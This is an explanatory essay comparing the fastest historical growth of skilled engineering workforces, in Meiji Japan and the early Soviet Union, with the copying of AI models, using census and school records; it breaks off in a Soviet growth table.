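# The fastest historical buildups of skilled industrial workforces, compared with copying AI workers

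## What is a skilled workforce, and how is its growth measured?

A skilled workforce is the part of a country's working population whose jobs need long training, including engineers, technicians, and skilled manual workers such as machinists and electricians. Countries that industrialised late started with very few of these people. Meiji Japan (1868–1912), the Soviet Union after 1928, and South Korea and Taiwan in the decades after 1950 had to train them quickly. Their school records, censuses and factory returns show roughly how fast a country can do that.

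Every person has to learn a job from the beginning. Canada's Ministry of State for Science and Technology (1981), in *Measurement of Stocks of S&T Personnel in Canada*, reproduces a scale from a government dictionary of occupations, which graded jobs by the time a worker needs to reach average performance. The scale runs from a short demonstration to more than ten years. A trained AI model, by contrast, is a file of numbers. Anyone who has the file can run it on as many computers as they can get, and each running instance (an AI copy) starts with all the skill of the original.

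To judge the size of that change, we can compare it with the fastest growth rate that any country has sustained for its skilled workforce. This human baseline is hard to determine, mostly because the people who counted skilled workers rarely used the same definition.

### Engineers, technicians and skilled workers

A catch-up economy is a country that industrialises by adopting technology already in use in richer countries. It needs people who can choose, install, run and repair equipment such as blast furnaces.

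An engineer has a higher technical education or holds a job that normally requires one. A technician has secondary technical schooling and supervises or supports production at the level below the engineer. A skilled worker is a manual worker who learned a trade through schooling, apprenticeship or practice.

Engineers are hard to count mainly because the definition covers people who hold the diploma or the post, and the two groups overlap only in part. The OECD's *Manual on the Measurement of Human Resources Devoted to S&T* (1995), a handbook on counting scientific and technical staff, includes anyone who meets either condition, so it covers both a taxi driver with a doctorate and a computer programmer who never finished secondary school. Counting diplomas measures how many people a country could call on, while counting posts measures how many it is using.

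American figures show how much the people trained as engineers can differ from the people working as engineers. *A General View of the Technological Professions* (Blank and Stigler, 1957) estimated that 226,000 graduates of engineering schools were in the American labour force in 1940. Only about 156,000 working engineers had four or more years of college, which suggests that about three-tenths of the graduates were doing something else. Around two-fifths of the people in engineers' jobs had no degree and had mostly learned on the job.

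Counting members of engineering societies gives another, usually smaller, number. Around 1950, American societies required full members to have an approved degree and at least four years of increasingly important engineering work, or ten years of such work without the degree, so even an excellent graduate three years out of a leading school would not qualify. For 1950, the societies and the Bureau of Labor Statistics put the number of American engineers at about 400,000, while the census, which let people describe their own occupation, found 540,000. Both figures are correct under their own definitions, but Blank and Stigler preferred the census for studying supply and demand because most other data, including employers' reports, come closer to its definition. Canada's Ministry of State for Science and Technology also pointed out that membership lists are often out of date and may leave out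 immigrants.

The boundary between engineer and technician shifts too, which can cause very large errors. American newspapers in the mid-2000s often reported that in 2004 the United States had graduated 70,000 engineers, India 350,000 and China 600,000. A Duke University study, *Framing the Engineering Outsourcing Debate*, rejected the comparison. As Bloomberg BusinessWeek's *The Real Problem with Outsourcing* (2006) explained, the Chinese total included mechanics and industrial technicians, whom an American count would leave out. By the OECD manual's estimate, including technicians almost doubles the number of scientific and technical staff in the organisation's member countries. The manual counts people with some education after secondary school as technicians. It counts people with only secondary technical schooling, the usual background of technicians in catch-up economies, only if they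 hold a technician's job. It excludes skilled manual workers, so measuring their growth requires other records.

### Stock and flow

The stock of skilled people is the number a country has on a given date. A flow is the number it gains or loses over a period, usually a year. The two fit together as in a bank account:

$$S_{t+1} = S_t - L_t + E_t$$

Next year's stock of skilled workers equals this year's stock, minus losses (L), plus new entrants (E). Losses are people who die, retire, emigrate or change occupation. Entrants are new graduates, immigrants, people returning after time away, and workers promoted into the job without the usual schooling. Students are not part of the stock until they finish, so a college that opens today adds nobody for several years.

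One of the better worked accounts covers American engineers from 1940 to 1950. It comes from Blank and Stigler's *Reconciliation of 1940 and 1950 Census Counts of Engineers* (1957):

| | Engineers |
|---|---|
| Stock in 1940 | 275,000 |
| Less deaths and retirements | 45,000 |
| Less moves to other occupations | 25,000 |
| Plus new engineering graduates | 179,000 |
| Plus new graduates in other subjects | 18,000 |
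| Plus former engineers who returned | 20,000 |
| Plus others, mostly without a degree | 103,000 |
| Stock in 1950 | 525,000 |

Blank and Stigler calculated the 103,000 by subtraction; nobody observed the figure directly. Their equation is therefore a useful test of the two censuses, because an absurd remainder would mean that one of them was wrong. Critics suspected that the 1950 census counted too many engineers. Dael Wolfle, who had written a survey of America's specialists, thought it quite possible that many of the engineers it counted "were not engineers by anybody's definition but their own". Blank and Stigler checked the remainder against earlier decades. At least 50,000 people without degrees had probably entered engineering in the 1920s, and demand was far stronger in the 1940s. The government had also run short, intensive college-level courses for war industry, and firms had promoted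 draughtsmen and similar staff into engineers' jobs. Blank and Stigler concluded that if the census overstated the number of engineers at all, it did so by fewer than 50,000.

Historians can also run the equation forwards to estimate a stock that no one counted. In *Engineering Growth*, a study of engineers and incomes in the Americas, Valencia Caicedo and Maloney (2020) added up each country's engineering graduates year by year from 1860 and assumed that 98.3% of the stock survived from one year to the next. The implied annual loss of 1.7% looks reasonable next to the American account, where 70,000 losses over ten years on an average stock of about 400,000 come to 1.75% a year. The method leaves out engineers without degrees. It also leaves out foreigners, whom Valencia Caicedo and Maloney excluded because they wanted to measure a country's own technical capacity.

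The loss term depends on how an engineer is defined. In a count of diplomas, people drop out only when they die or emigrate. In a count of posts, an engineer without a diploma also drops out on retirement or dismissal, so the count can shrink in a recession even if engineers keep their skills.

### Growth rate and doubling time

The annual growth rate is the constant yearly percentage that turns the first count into the last. If the stock goes from S₀ to S₁ over T years, the rate is

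$$g = \left(\frac{S_1}{S_0}\right)^{1/T} - 1$$

and the doubling time, the number of years the stock needs to double at that rate, is

$$D = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1+g)}$$

The number of American engineers grew from 275,000 to 525,000 in ten years, a factor of 1.909. The tenth root of 1.909 is 1.067, so the number grew by 6.7% a year, with a doubling time of 10.7 years. Dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate gives nearly the same doubling time. Subtracting the full 50,000 from the 1950 figure lowers the growth rate to 5.6%.

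In the stock-and-flow equation, a workforce's annual growth rate is its entrants minus its losses, each as a share of the current stock. To double in ten years, a profession must grow by 7.2% a year. If it loses 1.7% of its members a year, it must each year take in new people equal to 8.9% of its current size, so the number of entrants must rise as the profession grows.

It also shows that graduation figures alone are misleading. If the 179,000 engineering graduates had been the only entrants in the 1940s, the stock would have reached 384,000 and grown by 3.4% a year, about half the actual rate. The other half of the growth came from people who had never graduated from an engineering school. The growth figures don't show whether these people were as good as graduates. Blank and Stigler's *The Supply of Engineers* (1957) found that, with one or two exceptions, engineers without degrees were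 spread across the kinds of engineering work in much the same proportions as graduates. But that evidence came from members of professional societies, who had already passed a test of experience.

### The small-base effect

A country that starts with almost no skilled workers can easily achieve high percentage growth. If two countries each add 100 engineers a year, ignoring losses, the one that starts with 100 grows by 100% in the first year, while the one that starts with 10,000 grows by 1%.

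| Year | Small country: stock | Growth that year | Large country: stock | Growth that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | 10,000 | – |
| 1 | 200 | 100% | 10,100 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 300 | 50% | 10,200 | 1.0% |
| 5 | 600 | 20% | 10,500 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 1,100 | 10% | 11,000 | 0.9% |

Over the ten years, the small country's engineering workforce grows by an average of 27% a year and the large country's by just under 1%, even though their schools produce the same number of engineers. The small country's growth rate also falls steeply over the decade, although its schools' output never drops. To keep its first-year rate of 100%, it would have to add 200 engineers in the second year, 400 in the third and 51,200 in the tenth.

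At a loss rate of 1.7% a year, the large country loses 170 engineers in the first year and trains only 100, so its profession shrinks. The small country also trains 100 but loses only two. The training capacity that rapidly expands a new profession may therefore be too small to maintain an old one. If nothing else changed, both countries would approach a stock of about 5,900 engineers over several generations, because 1.7% of 5,900 is about 100.

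The number of American chemists rose from 774 to 1,969 in the 1870s, a gain of 154%. In the 1940s it rose by nearly 19,000, about sixteen times the increase of the 1870s, but the percentage gain was 33%.

### Three checks on a growth rate

Any claim that a country multiplied its engineers at some startling speed has to get past three checks.

- Was the definition the same at both dates? The American census of 1940 refused to class anyone under 35 as an engineer without four years of college, and the census of 1950 dropped that rule. Before statisticians adjusted for this and other changes, the 1940 stock stood at 245,000 instead of 275,000. Growth from the unadjusted figure comes out at 7.9% a year, so more than a percentage point of it is just paperwork.
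- How long was the period? The census found 7,094 American engineers in 1870, 7,061 in 1880 and 28,239 in 1890. Measured over the 1880s alone, the profession grew by 14.9% a year and doubled every five years. Measured from 1870 to 1890 it grew by 7.2%, and from 1870 to 1940 by 5.4%. Blank and Stigler suspected that the flat 1870s reflect nothing more than a stricter census. The leap that followed deserves some suspicion as well, since engineering schools probably turned out fewer than 5,000 graduates in the 1880s while the census total went up by 21,000.
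- How large was the starting stock? A rate needs the opening number and the number of people added printed next to it. New occupations often grow very fast, as Blank and Stigler noted. What they found unusual about American engineers and chemists was that the growth stayed so high while the two professions were approaching 1% of the entire labour force.

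## How did Meiji Japan train its first modern engineers?

In 1868 Japan had many skilled craftsmen but almost nobody who had studied Western engineering. Europe's first engineers came out of the crafts, and engineering schools gradually took over their training. In Japan, by contrast, engineers were a new occupation that arrived with foreign technology, according to the economic historian Hoshimi Uchida (1988) in *技術者の増加・分布と日本の工業化* ("The Growth and Distribution of Engineers and Japan's Industrialisation").

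The new government hired foreigners to build railways, telegraph lines and ships. It arranged for Japanese to learn from them, at first on site or abroad and later in a college in Tokyo. By Uchida's count, Japan had 86 working engineers in 1880 and 14,162 in 1920, an average growth of 13.6% a year. The true rate was probably lower, because the count leaves out most of the people who learned engineering on the job and starts when foreigners were still doing much of the work.

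### Foreign advisers

Japan employed foreign advisers (*oyatoi gaikokujin*) before the Meiji government took power. In the 1860s the shogunate, the military government that fell in 1868, employed Frenchmen at its shipyard in Yokosuka. Uemura (2008), in *Salaries of Oyatoi (Japan's Foreign Employees) in Early Meiji*, merged two published registers and traced 2,690 foreigners whom Japanese employers hired up to 1890. About 42% were British, 15% American and 12% French, and they stayed a little over three years on average. Their number peaked at more than 900 in 1874, according to Uemura's later *近代日本における工学士勤務先の産業分類* ("An Industrial Classification of Engineering Graduates' Workplaces in Modern Japan", 2017).

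| Job | Foreigners hired up to 1890 | Average pay, yen a month |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 380 | 310 |
| Technical staff of uncertain rank | 242 | 213 |
| Skilled workers | 992 | 119 |
| Teachers | 585 | 206 |

The other 491 were mostly clerks, seamen and doctors. The skilled-worker category also includes cooks and entertainers, and 192 of its members came from elsewhere in Asia. Even so, Japan hired roughly two Western skilled workers for every Western engineer. Uemura tentatively suggests that the first imported machines needed people who could install, run and mend them, and that once Japanese workers had learned to do this, the country needed engineers who could choose the next generation of equipment. In the registers, engineers begin to outnumber skilled workers in about 1883, though the records become sparse after 1880.

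The pay was enormous by Japanese standards. A police officer started on 4 yen a month in 1874, according to Wada's *Seeking employment during Japan's early industrialisation* (2024), so one foreign engineer cost about as much as 78 new policemen. Even the president of the University of Tokyo received 400 yen in 1877. Yoshida found pay records for 123 foreign teachers of the period, and 26 of them earned more than that (*Educational systems for the training of scientists and engineers in Meiji Japan*).

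Other countries had paid British workers much smaller premiums over local wages. British labourers on a French railway in the 1840s earned 1.3 to 1.4 times what the French earned, and British workers in a Norwegian textile company in the 1860s earned about one and a half times the local wage. Uemura calculates that Western skilled workers in Japan earned six to thirteen times as much as a Japanese stonemason. Part of this gap was due to distance, since the voyage to England still took 58 days in 1877. Japan also paid in silver, which lost value against the pound after 1872. The number of foreigners in Japan then rose and fell with their average pay in sterling (correlation 0.77).

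The government began to let its foreign employees go soon after hiring them. It employed 527 foreigners in 1875 and 321 in 1878, and the number in engineering fell from 205 to 118. According to Yoshida, this was because Japanese staff had gained enough experience to take over and because the government could barely afford the foreigners. Their salaries took about 14% of the Ministry of Education's budget in 1874, and foreign professors took about a third of the University of Tokyo's budget in its first year. The Japan Mint started work in April 1871 with Western machinery and experts. Endō, one of its senior managers, ended many of the experts' contracts in August 1874, as nippon.com's *Meiji Modernizers* recounts. Private employers kept hiring foreigners for longer.

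### Students abroad and training on site

More than five hundred Japanese students went abroad between 1868 and 1874, most often to the United States and second most often to Britain. Over the whole Meiji period, more students who went abroad studied engineering than any other field. Of the returning engineers whose careers Yoshida could trace, almost a quarter went into the navy, about 15% into railways and 9% into mining.

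Sending students abroad was also expensive and hard to control. After 1871 the Ministry of Education had to take over the bills of students sent by the feudal domains. Some did little work, and others switched from the practical subjects the state wanted to ones they preferred. By 1873 grants for study abroad took up about 18% of the ministry's budget. The ministry abolished them that year and offered loans instead, and the number of students leaving dropped sharply.

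Many more people learned in Japan, alongside foreign engineers. Shipyards at Nagasaki and Yokosuka and the railway at Osaka set up training units where foreign engineers taught Japanese staff. Tsunekawa (2003), in *An Analysis of the Early Electrical Engineers in Meiji Japan*, found that officials who happened to speak English put up the first telegraph lines under foreign instruction, and that former students of a telegraph school later did most of the work. Knowing a foreign language often helped people enter engineering. *From French Learner to Mechanical Engineer* (Suzuki, 2007) follows Ono Shōsaku, who started out learning French and became a mechanical engineer.

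Uchida groups these people together in a class usually translated as "pioneers": scholars of Western learning who changed profession, students of the site schools, and those who had studied abroad before Japan had its own engineering schools. In 1880 they made up 61 of the 86 engineers.

### The Imperial College of Engineering

The Ministry of Public Works, set up in 1870, ran the state's railways, mines, telegraphs and lighthouses. It hired more foreigners than any other ministry, about a quarter of everyone in Uemura's registers. Yamao Yōzō, a senior official there, had studied in Glasgow and wanted a school to train Japanese to replace the foreigners. The ministry founded the school in 1871, opened it in August 1873 with 32 students, and renamed it the Imperial College of Engineering in 1877. Its first principal was Henry Dyer, a 24-year-old engineer from the University of Glasgow, and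 all its professors were British.

Dyer designed a course of six years in three stages:

1. Two years of introductory study.
2. Two years in one specialism. The college offered civil and mechanical engineering, telegraphy, architecture, practical chemistry, mining and metallurgy, and added shipbuilding in 1882.
3. Two years of practice at the ministry's own mines, railways, lighthouses and telegraph works, under the departments that ran them.

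The plan drew on the British tradition, in which engineers learned by doing, and on the curriculum of the polytechnic in Zurich. It also suited the ministry, which had building sites all over the country and needed people to staff them. In return for a scholarship, students promised to work for the government for seven years.

The college produced no graduates for its first six years. The first 23 students graduated in 1879, and 211 of the 493 it admitted had graduated by the time it closed in 1886. According to Wada, another 100 finished their degrees at the university that absorbed the college, which leaves 182, or 37%, who never graduated from either. At that rate, a government would have had to admit about eight students for every five engineers it wanted.

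The college quickly began hiring its own graduates as teachers. Ten joined the teaching staff in 1882, nine years after the college opened, and eight more in 1883. Without them, the number of engineers Japan could train would have remained limited by the number of British professors it could pay for.

The University of Tokyo offered a second, more academic route. Its Faculty of Science taught engineering in three years, left practical work to the summer vacations, and had 58 engineering graduates by 1886. The government abolished the Ministry of Public Works in 1885 and merged the two programmes the next year into the College of Engineering of the new Imperial University. Six of the college's seven original associate professors had graduated from the Imperial College of Engineering.

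European universities mostly excluded engineering at the time, so a university with an engineering faculty was unusual, and Uchida considers it an advantage for Japan's industrialisation. However, Choi writes in the notes to *Consolidating the Collar Line* (2020) that the share of hands-on training in the engineering curriculum fell dramatically between 1873 and 1890.

### The higher technical schools

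Japan built its system from the top down. The Ministry of Education opened a school for intermediate technical training in 1874 but closed it within three years because the school offered only simple practice. The ministry tried again in 1881 with the Tokyo Worker School, where the course lasted two and a half years at first and three years from 1882.

Officials meant the Tokyo school to train skilled workers. Choi shows how its teachers instead helped students into salaried posts, because both teachers and students wanted to avoid the stigma of manual work. The school took in 75 students in 1895 and 141 in 1899. In 1901 it became a higher technical school, a college one level below the university. Osaka had a similar school, founded in 1896, and the government later added others in cities such as Nagoya, Sendai and Kumamoto.

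Graduates of these schools count as engineers under the definitions used here because of their diplomas, but they didn't get the same jobs as university graduates. A Ministry of Education survey found 147 graduates of the Tokyo and Osaka schools in technical posts in 1902. Of these, 121 were assistant technicians and only 26 were head technicians, while Tokyo's university graduates held 178 of the 333 head technicians' posts. As late as 1937, a graduate of a higher technical school commonly needed twenty years to rise from assistant to head technician, so many spent half a career in posts closer to a technician's than an engineer's.

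### How fast did the number of engineers grow?

For 1880 and 1890, Uchida relied on directories of government officials and the journal of the national engineering society, and from 1900 mainly on lists of graduates. Each count is the stock of engineers at work in the given year. It leaves out architects, except those in industrial departments of the government and in private firms.

| | 1880 | 1890 | 1900 | 1910 | 1920 |
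|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pioneers | 61 | 89 | 54 | 34 | – |
| University graduates | 25 | 314 | 859 | 1,921 | 5,025 |
| Higher technical school graduates | – | 79 | 652 | 3,123 | 9,137 |
| All engineers | 86 | 482 | 1,565 | 5,078 | 14,162 |
| Annual growth over the past ten years | – | 18.8% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% |
| Share working in private firms | 0% | 38% | 53% | 56% | 73% |

The number of engineers in Japan doubled in four years in the 1880s, in a little under six in the next two decades, and in just under seven in the 1910s. The growth rate fell mostly because Japan started with so few engineers. It added about 40 a year in the 1880s and about 910 a year in the 1910s. Growth averaged 11.9% a year from 1890 to 1920, the period least affected by the small starting number. Uchida found no faster growth in Britain, Germany, France or the United States.

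The figure of 314 university graduates at work in 1890 roughly fits what the schools reported. The Imperial College and the University of Tokyo had trained 269 engineers between them by 1886, and some of the college's remaining students graduated from the Imperial University over the next few years.

The number of university-trained engineers grew by 9.7% a year between 1890 and 1920. The total number of engineers grew faster, by 11.9% a year, because the share from higher technical schools rose from a sixth to almost two thirds. Their three-year courses were easier to expand than university degrees, and private firms were glad to hire the graduates. Uchida suspects that companies at first couldn't get or afford many university graduates and hired from the higher technical schools instead. The shift towards these schools shortened the average length of training, so 9.7% is closer to the growth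 rate of fully trained engineers.

### The engineers who learned at work

In 1892 the national engineering society's roster listed 1,395 engineers, nearly three times Uchida's total for 1890. Uemura sorted the members by training:

| How they trained | Share of members | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| At work, mainly in state factories under foreigners or Japanese who had studied abroad | 67.2% | 940 |
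| Abroad or in the ministry's own training schools | 4.8% | 70 |
| Tokyo Worker School | 2.7% | 40 |
| Imperial College, University of Tokyo or Imperial University | 25.2% | 350 |

Without the people who learned at work, about 460 members remain, close to Uchida's 482. The two sources agree about the graduates but differ over some 900 people without a diploma, only a few of whom Uchida counts among the pioneers.

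These people can reasonably be called engineers. Of the 202 railway members Uemura could identify, 75% had learned at work and only 13% had university degrees, and they were responsible for a fast-growing network. American employers also still relied heavily on engineers without degrees in 1940. But the roster doesn't record what each member could do, and some may have been closer to foremen or technicians.

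We can still use the roster to put limits on the growth rate. Going from 1,395 engineers in 1892 to Uchida's 14,162 in 1920 means growth of 8.6% a year. That must be too low if the roster is right, because the 1920 figure leaves out engineers who had learned at work, and there were surely some left. Uchida's own series grows by 11.9% a year, which is too high for the whole profession unless engineers without diplomas increased as fast as those with them. Nothing suggests that they did, since schools were taking over their training. The total number of Japanese engineers therefore grew by between 8.6% and 11.9% a year over these three decades.

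The 18.8% annual growth rate for the 1880s needs a larger correction. Japan in 1880 probably had several hundred people who had learned engineering at work, although nobody has counted them. Yoshida's figures also imply that about 100 foreigners still held government engineering jobs that year, more than Uchida's 86 Japanese. Adding those 100 to the starting stock cuts the decade's growth to about 10% a year, though including the foreigners who remained in 1890 would raise it slightly. Much of the decade's apparent growth was Japanese engineers replacing people who already held those jobs.

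### Graduates without posts

Japan had 86 engineers, but critics of the college had predicted before it opened that its graduates would have nothing to do, because the country had no industry for engineers to work in. A graduate of the college recalled in 1891 that Yamao had answered, "if you create people, they will find industry".

For more than a decade, the evidence favored the critics. The ministry had planned to hire the graduates itself, but by October 1875, four years before the first students graduated, it was already making rules for putting surplus engineers on leave. Budget cuts followed, and from 1878 nearly all new students had to pay their own way. In May 1882 the ministry released its scholarship students from their seven years of required service because it could no longer promise them jobs. Wada found that of the 25 chemistry graduates from 1879 to 1885, only two took their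 first jobs in private industry, while 22 went to central or local government or to schools. There is no record for the remaining graduate.

Wada's other evidence comes mostly from memoirs, including a collection by 17 graduates published in 1931. Wada warns that old men who have done well tend to exaggerate their early hardships, and those who failed rarely wrote anything. But the stories agree with the official records. Iwasaki Hikomatsu graduated in mechanical engineering in 1883 and was free of his obligation to the state, but could not get a job until a personal contact brought him into the navy. Kadono Chōkurō finished a civil engineering degree in 1891, at the bottom of a slump, when the government had no place for a railway engineer. He went to the United States and returned in 1896, after the war with China had set off a boom. He then had offers from all sides, which he attributed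 to an improvement in society rather than in himself.

Cost was one reason firms did not want engineers. When a government minister visited a cement works at Onoda in 1883, he was astonished that it had no engineer. The manager feared the fee even for an inspection, so the minister sent the ministry's chief engineer at public expense. The engineer found nothing to correct, and a firm that could run a plant that well without an engineer had little reason to pay an engineer's salary.

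Many workshops also had no role for an engineer. Foremen hired, trained, paid and dismissed the workers, set the pace of work, and guarded their own methods. Kuwada Gonpei, who joined the Kawasaki shipyard in 1903, remembered that craftsmen would not start a job on a supervisor's order without their foreman's permission. Young university engineers could only walk quietly round the factory. In spinning mills, too, older craftsmen and school-trained engineers competed until after the First World War.

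More than 80% of the Imperial University's science and engineering students in 1890 came from former samurai families, a class that made up about a fifteenth of the population. Wada's 2007 thesis, *Engineering Education and the Spirit of Samurai*, argues that samurai loyalty and rivalry drove the college's students to master Western technology. Their samurai background also made them want to be government officials. In 1884 a graduate turned down a post at a Tokyo gas company when he learned that it would become a private business, because he saw no honour in working for one.

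Booms changed this faster than persuasion did. During the wave of new companies between 1886 and 1889, Sugahara Kōran left the government's railway bureau, where he earned 35 yen a month, for a private employer that paid him 120. Such a large raise is a sign that engineers were scarce, only five years after Iwasaki could not find any work. The slump of 1890 then left Kadono's class of railway engineers unable to find jobs. Because the course took six years, a student who entered in a boom could easily graduate in a depression, and no school could adjust its numbers in time.

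So in these decades the growth in working engineers depended on the supply of jobs as well as the capacity of the schools. For about the first fifteen years, jobs were often the tighter limit. The state kept the profession going by employing engineers whom industry would not yet hire, which was possible because there were so few of them. In 1890 the whole government had 300 engineers.

A writer of the time, quoted by Wada, said that by about 1910 Imperial University students had come to prefer companies to government offices. Uchida (1979), in *明治後期民間企業の技術者分布* ("The Distribution of Engineers in Private Firms in the Late Meiji Period"), traces how companies in railways, mining, cotton and electricity first relied on a single all-round engineer, then divided the work among several, and finally built up a hierarchy. Complaints about the quality of graduates continued. Around 1910 Ōkōchi Masatoshi,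 a professor at Tokyo, thought the university course focused too much on design and taught too little about running a factory, and he warned companies that the graduates with the highest degrees were the least useful at first.

The First World War then brought the demand that the college's founders had hoped for. Between 1910 and 1920 the number of engineers in private firms grew by 13.8% a year, compared with 5.4% in government. Uchida (1988) found in *Distribution of Engineers and Their Roles in the Changing Business, 1920* that the number of engineers in the metal, electrical, chemical and engineering industries grew between fivefold and thirteenfold. The number of firms with more than 20 engineers rose from 20 to 70 over the decade. By its end, 36 large companies had hired new graduates in particular subjects almost every year since 1905.

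## How did the Soviet Union multiply its engineers after 1928?

Meiji Japan trained engineers before its industry had jobs for them, whereas the Soviet Union had the jobs first. In 1928 its government began the First Five-Year Plan, a centrally directed programme to build heavy industry rapidly. The planners expected to be 15,000 engineers short, according to *Formation of the system of training and staffing of industrial enterprises* (Lozin, 2024), a study of factories in Stalingrad.

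Soviet factories usually counted engineers and technicians together as engineering-technical workers (ITR, from the Russian initials). The category also included practitioners (*praktiki*), who held these posts without the schooling for them. In large-scale industry it grew from 97,300 people at the end of 1928 to 376,600 at the end of 1932, or about 40% a year. Industry took on some 308,000 people as engineers and technicians in those four years, while colleges graduated about 60,000 engineers. New engineering graduates therefore made up at most a fifth of the newcomers.

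### The attack on the old engineers

Most Soviet engineers in 1928 had begun their careers before the 1917 revolution, and the Communist Party distrusted them. Only 138 Communist engineers worked in industrial enterprises that year, according to Fitzpatrick's *Stalin and the Making of a New Elite, 1928-1939* (1979). Factories typically had a Communist director, often a former worker with little education, and non-party engineers who in practice made the technical decisions.

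In March 1928 the state prosecutor announced a trial of mining engineers from Shakhty, a town in the Donbass coalfield, for sabotage and conspiracy with foreign powers. The court tried 53 men, and the state executed five of them. *From Inzhener to ITR* (Vidumsky, 2011), a master's thesis that draws heavily on the historians Fitzpatrick and Kendall Bailes, describes the evidence that Stalin's circle staged the affair as circumstantial but strong. More arrests followed, and estimates for 1928–32 range from 2,000, the official Soviet number, to 7,000. Industry employed about 18,000 engineers in 1928, so the lowest estimate equals one-ninth of that number and the highest nearly two-fifths.

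Fitzpatrick argues that the Soviet government jailed engineers it needed because Stalin worried as much about his own managers as about the engineers. Communists who didn't understand the technology could not tell when an expert was misleading them, so Communists had to become engineers. Bailes puts more weight on party politics. Stalin's rivals wanted to protect the old experts, and the trials made those rivals look soft on class enemies. One rival, the head of government Alexei Rykov, argued in April 1928 that industrialisation would fail without the old engineers' support.

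Some of those arrested kept working as engineers. The secret police used some as forced labour, and the authorities barred others from living in the central cities, which pushed them towards places like Stalingrad. At the shipyard there in 1930, the party secretary ordered close surveillance of two engineers serving their sentences on the job. After 1931 the state made fewer arrests and offered engineers better pay and privileges instead.

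### Smaller colleges and shorter courses

The Soviet Union had trained its engineers in polytechnics, which taught several branches of engineering and answered to the education ministries of the republics. In July 1928 and November 1929, the party's Central Committee decided to hand the technical colleges to the ministries that ran industry (Shulepova 1974, *Деятельность Всесоюзного комитета по высшему техническому образованию*, "The Work of the All-Union Committee for Higher Technical Education"). Each ministry wanted specialists quickly for its own plants, so officials split the polytechnics into institutes that each served one branch of industry.

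Aleksei Chuianov's education illustrates how far this went. The party sent him to the Lomonosov Mechanical Institute in Moscow in 1929. Officials broke up the institute while he was studying, and he graduated from the Moscow Chemical-Technological Institute of the Meat Industry.

Soviet historians often quote a rise in the number of higher schools of all kinds from 148 in 1927/28 to 832 in 1932/33, but this exaggerates the expansion because many of the new schools were fragments of old ones. In the Russian Republic, by far the largest part of the Union, the number of higher schools rose about five and a half times over the same five years, from 90 to 493, according to a 1958 handbook on education and culture. The number of students not quite tripled, from 114,200 to 331,800, so the average school shrank from about 1,270 students to about 670. Industrial managers opened some institutes without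 the government's permission. A few had barely two hundred students and no building, laboratory or qualified teachers of their own.

An engineering degree usually took five years. Between 1928 and 1931 the leadership constantly pressed for shorter degrees, and according to Vidumsky, colleges saved time by teaching each student a narrower subject. Locomotive design and railway wagon design, for example, were separate degrees. Colleges also taught less general science and dropped training in costs and management.

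The Stalingrad Mechanical Institute, founded in 1930 to supply the city's new tractor plant, had 236 students in its first year and 836 full-time students by 1935. Only 46 of its 120 teachers were permanent staff, and only one of those 46 held an academic degree. The other 74 were part-timers, mostly engineers whose teaching took time away from their jobs at local factories, which were already short of engineers. The institute still trained about 1,300 engineers between 1930 and 1940, though some of them left for other cities.

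### Workers and Communists as students

The new places went mainly to adult workers and party members. According to Fitzpatrick, more than 100,000 workers and Communists entered higher technical schools under this policy.

Formal selection accounts for only a small part of that. From 1928 to 1931 the party picked almost 10,000 of its members for engineering and other colleges, and the trade unions picked another nine or ten thousand people, most of them also Communists. The others applied on their own, in a rush that began in the winter of 1929–30. More colleges were opening by then, and Fitzpatrick suspects that people also applied to avoid the alternatives. A young Communist who didn't go to college might have to go to the countryside to force peasants into collective farms, or to a remote construction site such as the steel city of Magnitogorsk.

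By the beginning of 1933, 106,000 Communists were studying in higher education, almost two thirds of them in engineering. Many students had been out of school for years, and by Bailes's count 60% were over thirty when they started. Leonid Brezhnev, who later led the country, worked at a metallurgical plant in his home town while he studied at the local institute and graduated in 1935.

His date is typical, since most of these students were due to graduate between 1935 and 1937, well after the First Five-Year Plan had ended. The government had invested heavily in engineers who would graduate too late to help the factories it was building at the time.

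### Promotion from the factory floor

In the meantime, the factories filled the posts with the people they had, promoting 140,638 workers straight from the bench to responsible administrative and specialist positions between 1928 and 1933. Most learned on the job to be plant technicians, engineers or managers. Fitzpatrick takes the number from an official November 1933 survey, which covered more than 800,000 people in such positions and excluded the army, the police and the party's own offices. According to Vidumsky, practitioners without formal qualifications met more than half the demand for new technicians during the plan.

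Factories tried to give workers some schooling after promoting them. The Stalingrad Tractor Plant set up a "Workers' University" in May 1930 with three levels, the lowest for unskilled workers and the highest for engineers in a narrow speciality. It had produced 287 technicians by 1933. At the city's Red October steel plant, 210 people were training to become technicians in factory courses in 1930. The plant's own engineers taught these courses, but they could not teach the advanced subjects.

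Promoting workers filled posts immediately, but it took skilled people off the shop floor just as the factories were absorbing millions of untrained recruits. Many managers disliked it. According to Fitzpatrick, any Communist who had run a large organisation was likely to see workers promoted to office jobs as a nuisance.

### Foreign engineers and firms

The Soviet Union also bought engineering from abroad, much of it through 170 technical assistance contracts, worth 93 million roubles, that it signed with foreign companies between 1923 and 1933. The Great Depression made it easier to recruit Western specialists, because many were looking for work. Some entered the country as tourists and found factory jobs after they arrived.

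Foreigners helped design the Stalingrad Tractor Plant, installed its imported machinery and introduced the assembly line. Historians cited by Lozin estimate that about 364 foreign specialists lived in the city during the plan, 69 of them engineers or technicians. They also find that 500 American and 50 German engineers came to build the plant, but most stayed only briefly. As in Japan, the foreigners were expensive and did not stay long, and by 1938 no more than 59 were left in the city's industry.

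Soviet engineers also trained abroad. One agreement allowed up to 30 of them to work as trainees in Krupp's German plants, and specialists from the tractor plant trained in American factories before it opened.

*Russia's Engineers* (Shimkin 1955) argued that these imports made the narrow Soviet degree workable. Western firms designed and built many of the new plants before 1935, so the country needed many people to supervise routine production and relatively few who could design something new. Shimkin was an analyst at the US Department of Commerce during the Cold War and had an obvious interest in Soviet weaknesses, but the argument fits what the colleges taught. It also means that the count of Soviet engineers leaves out part of the engineering in these factories.

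### How fast did the number grow?

The best yearly series comes from a 1936 Soviet statistical handbook. It covers large-scale industry, which in Soviet usage meant roughly any plant with at least 16 workers and an engine, or at least 30 workers without one.

| Year | Engineering-technical workers at year's end | Growth that year | People taken on that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1928 | 97,300 | 5.6% | 9,100 |
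| 1929 | 112,600 | 15.7% | 19,800 |
| 1930 | 193,100 | 71.5% | 78,200 |
| 1931 | 290,900 | 50.6% | 109,400 |
| 1932 | 376,600 | 29.5% | 100,700 |
| 1933 | 391,700 | 4.0% | 30,800 |
| 1934 | 446,000 | 13.9% | 72,100 |
| 1935 | 509,100 | 14.1% | 83,500 |

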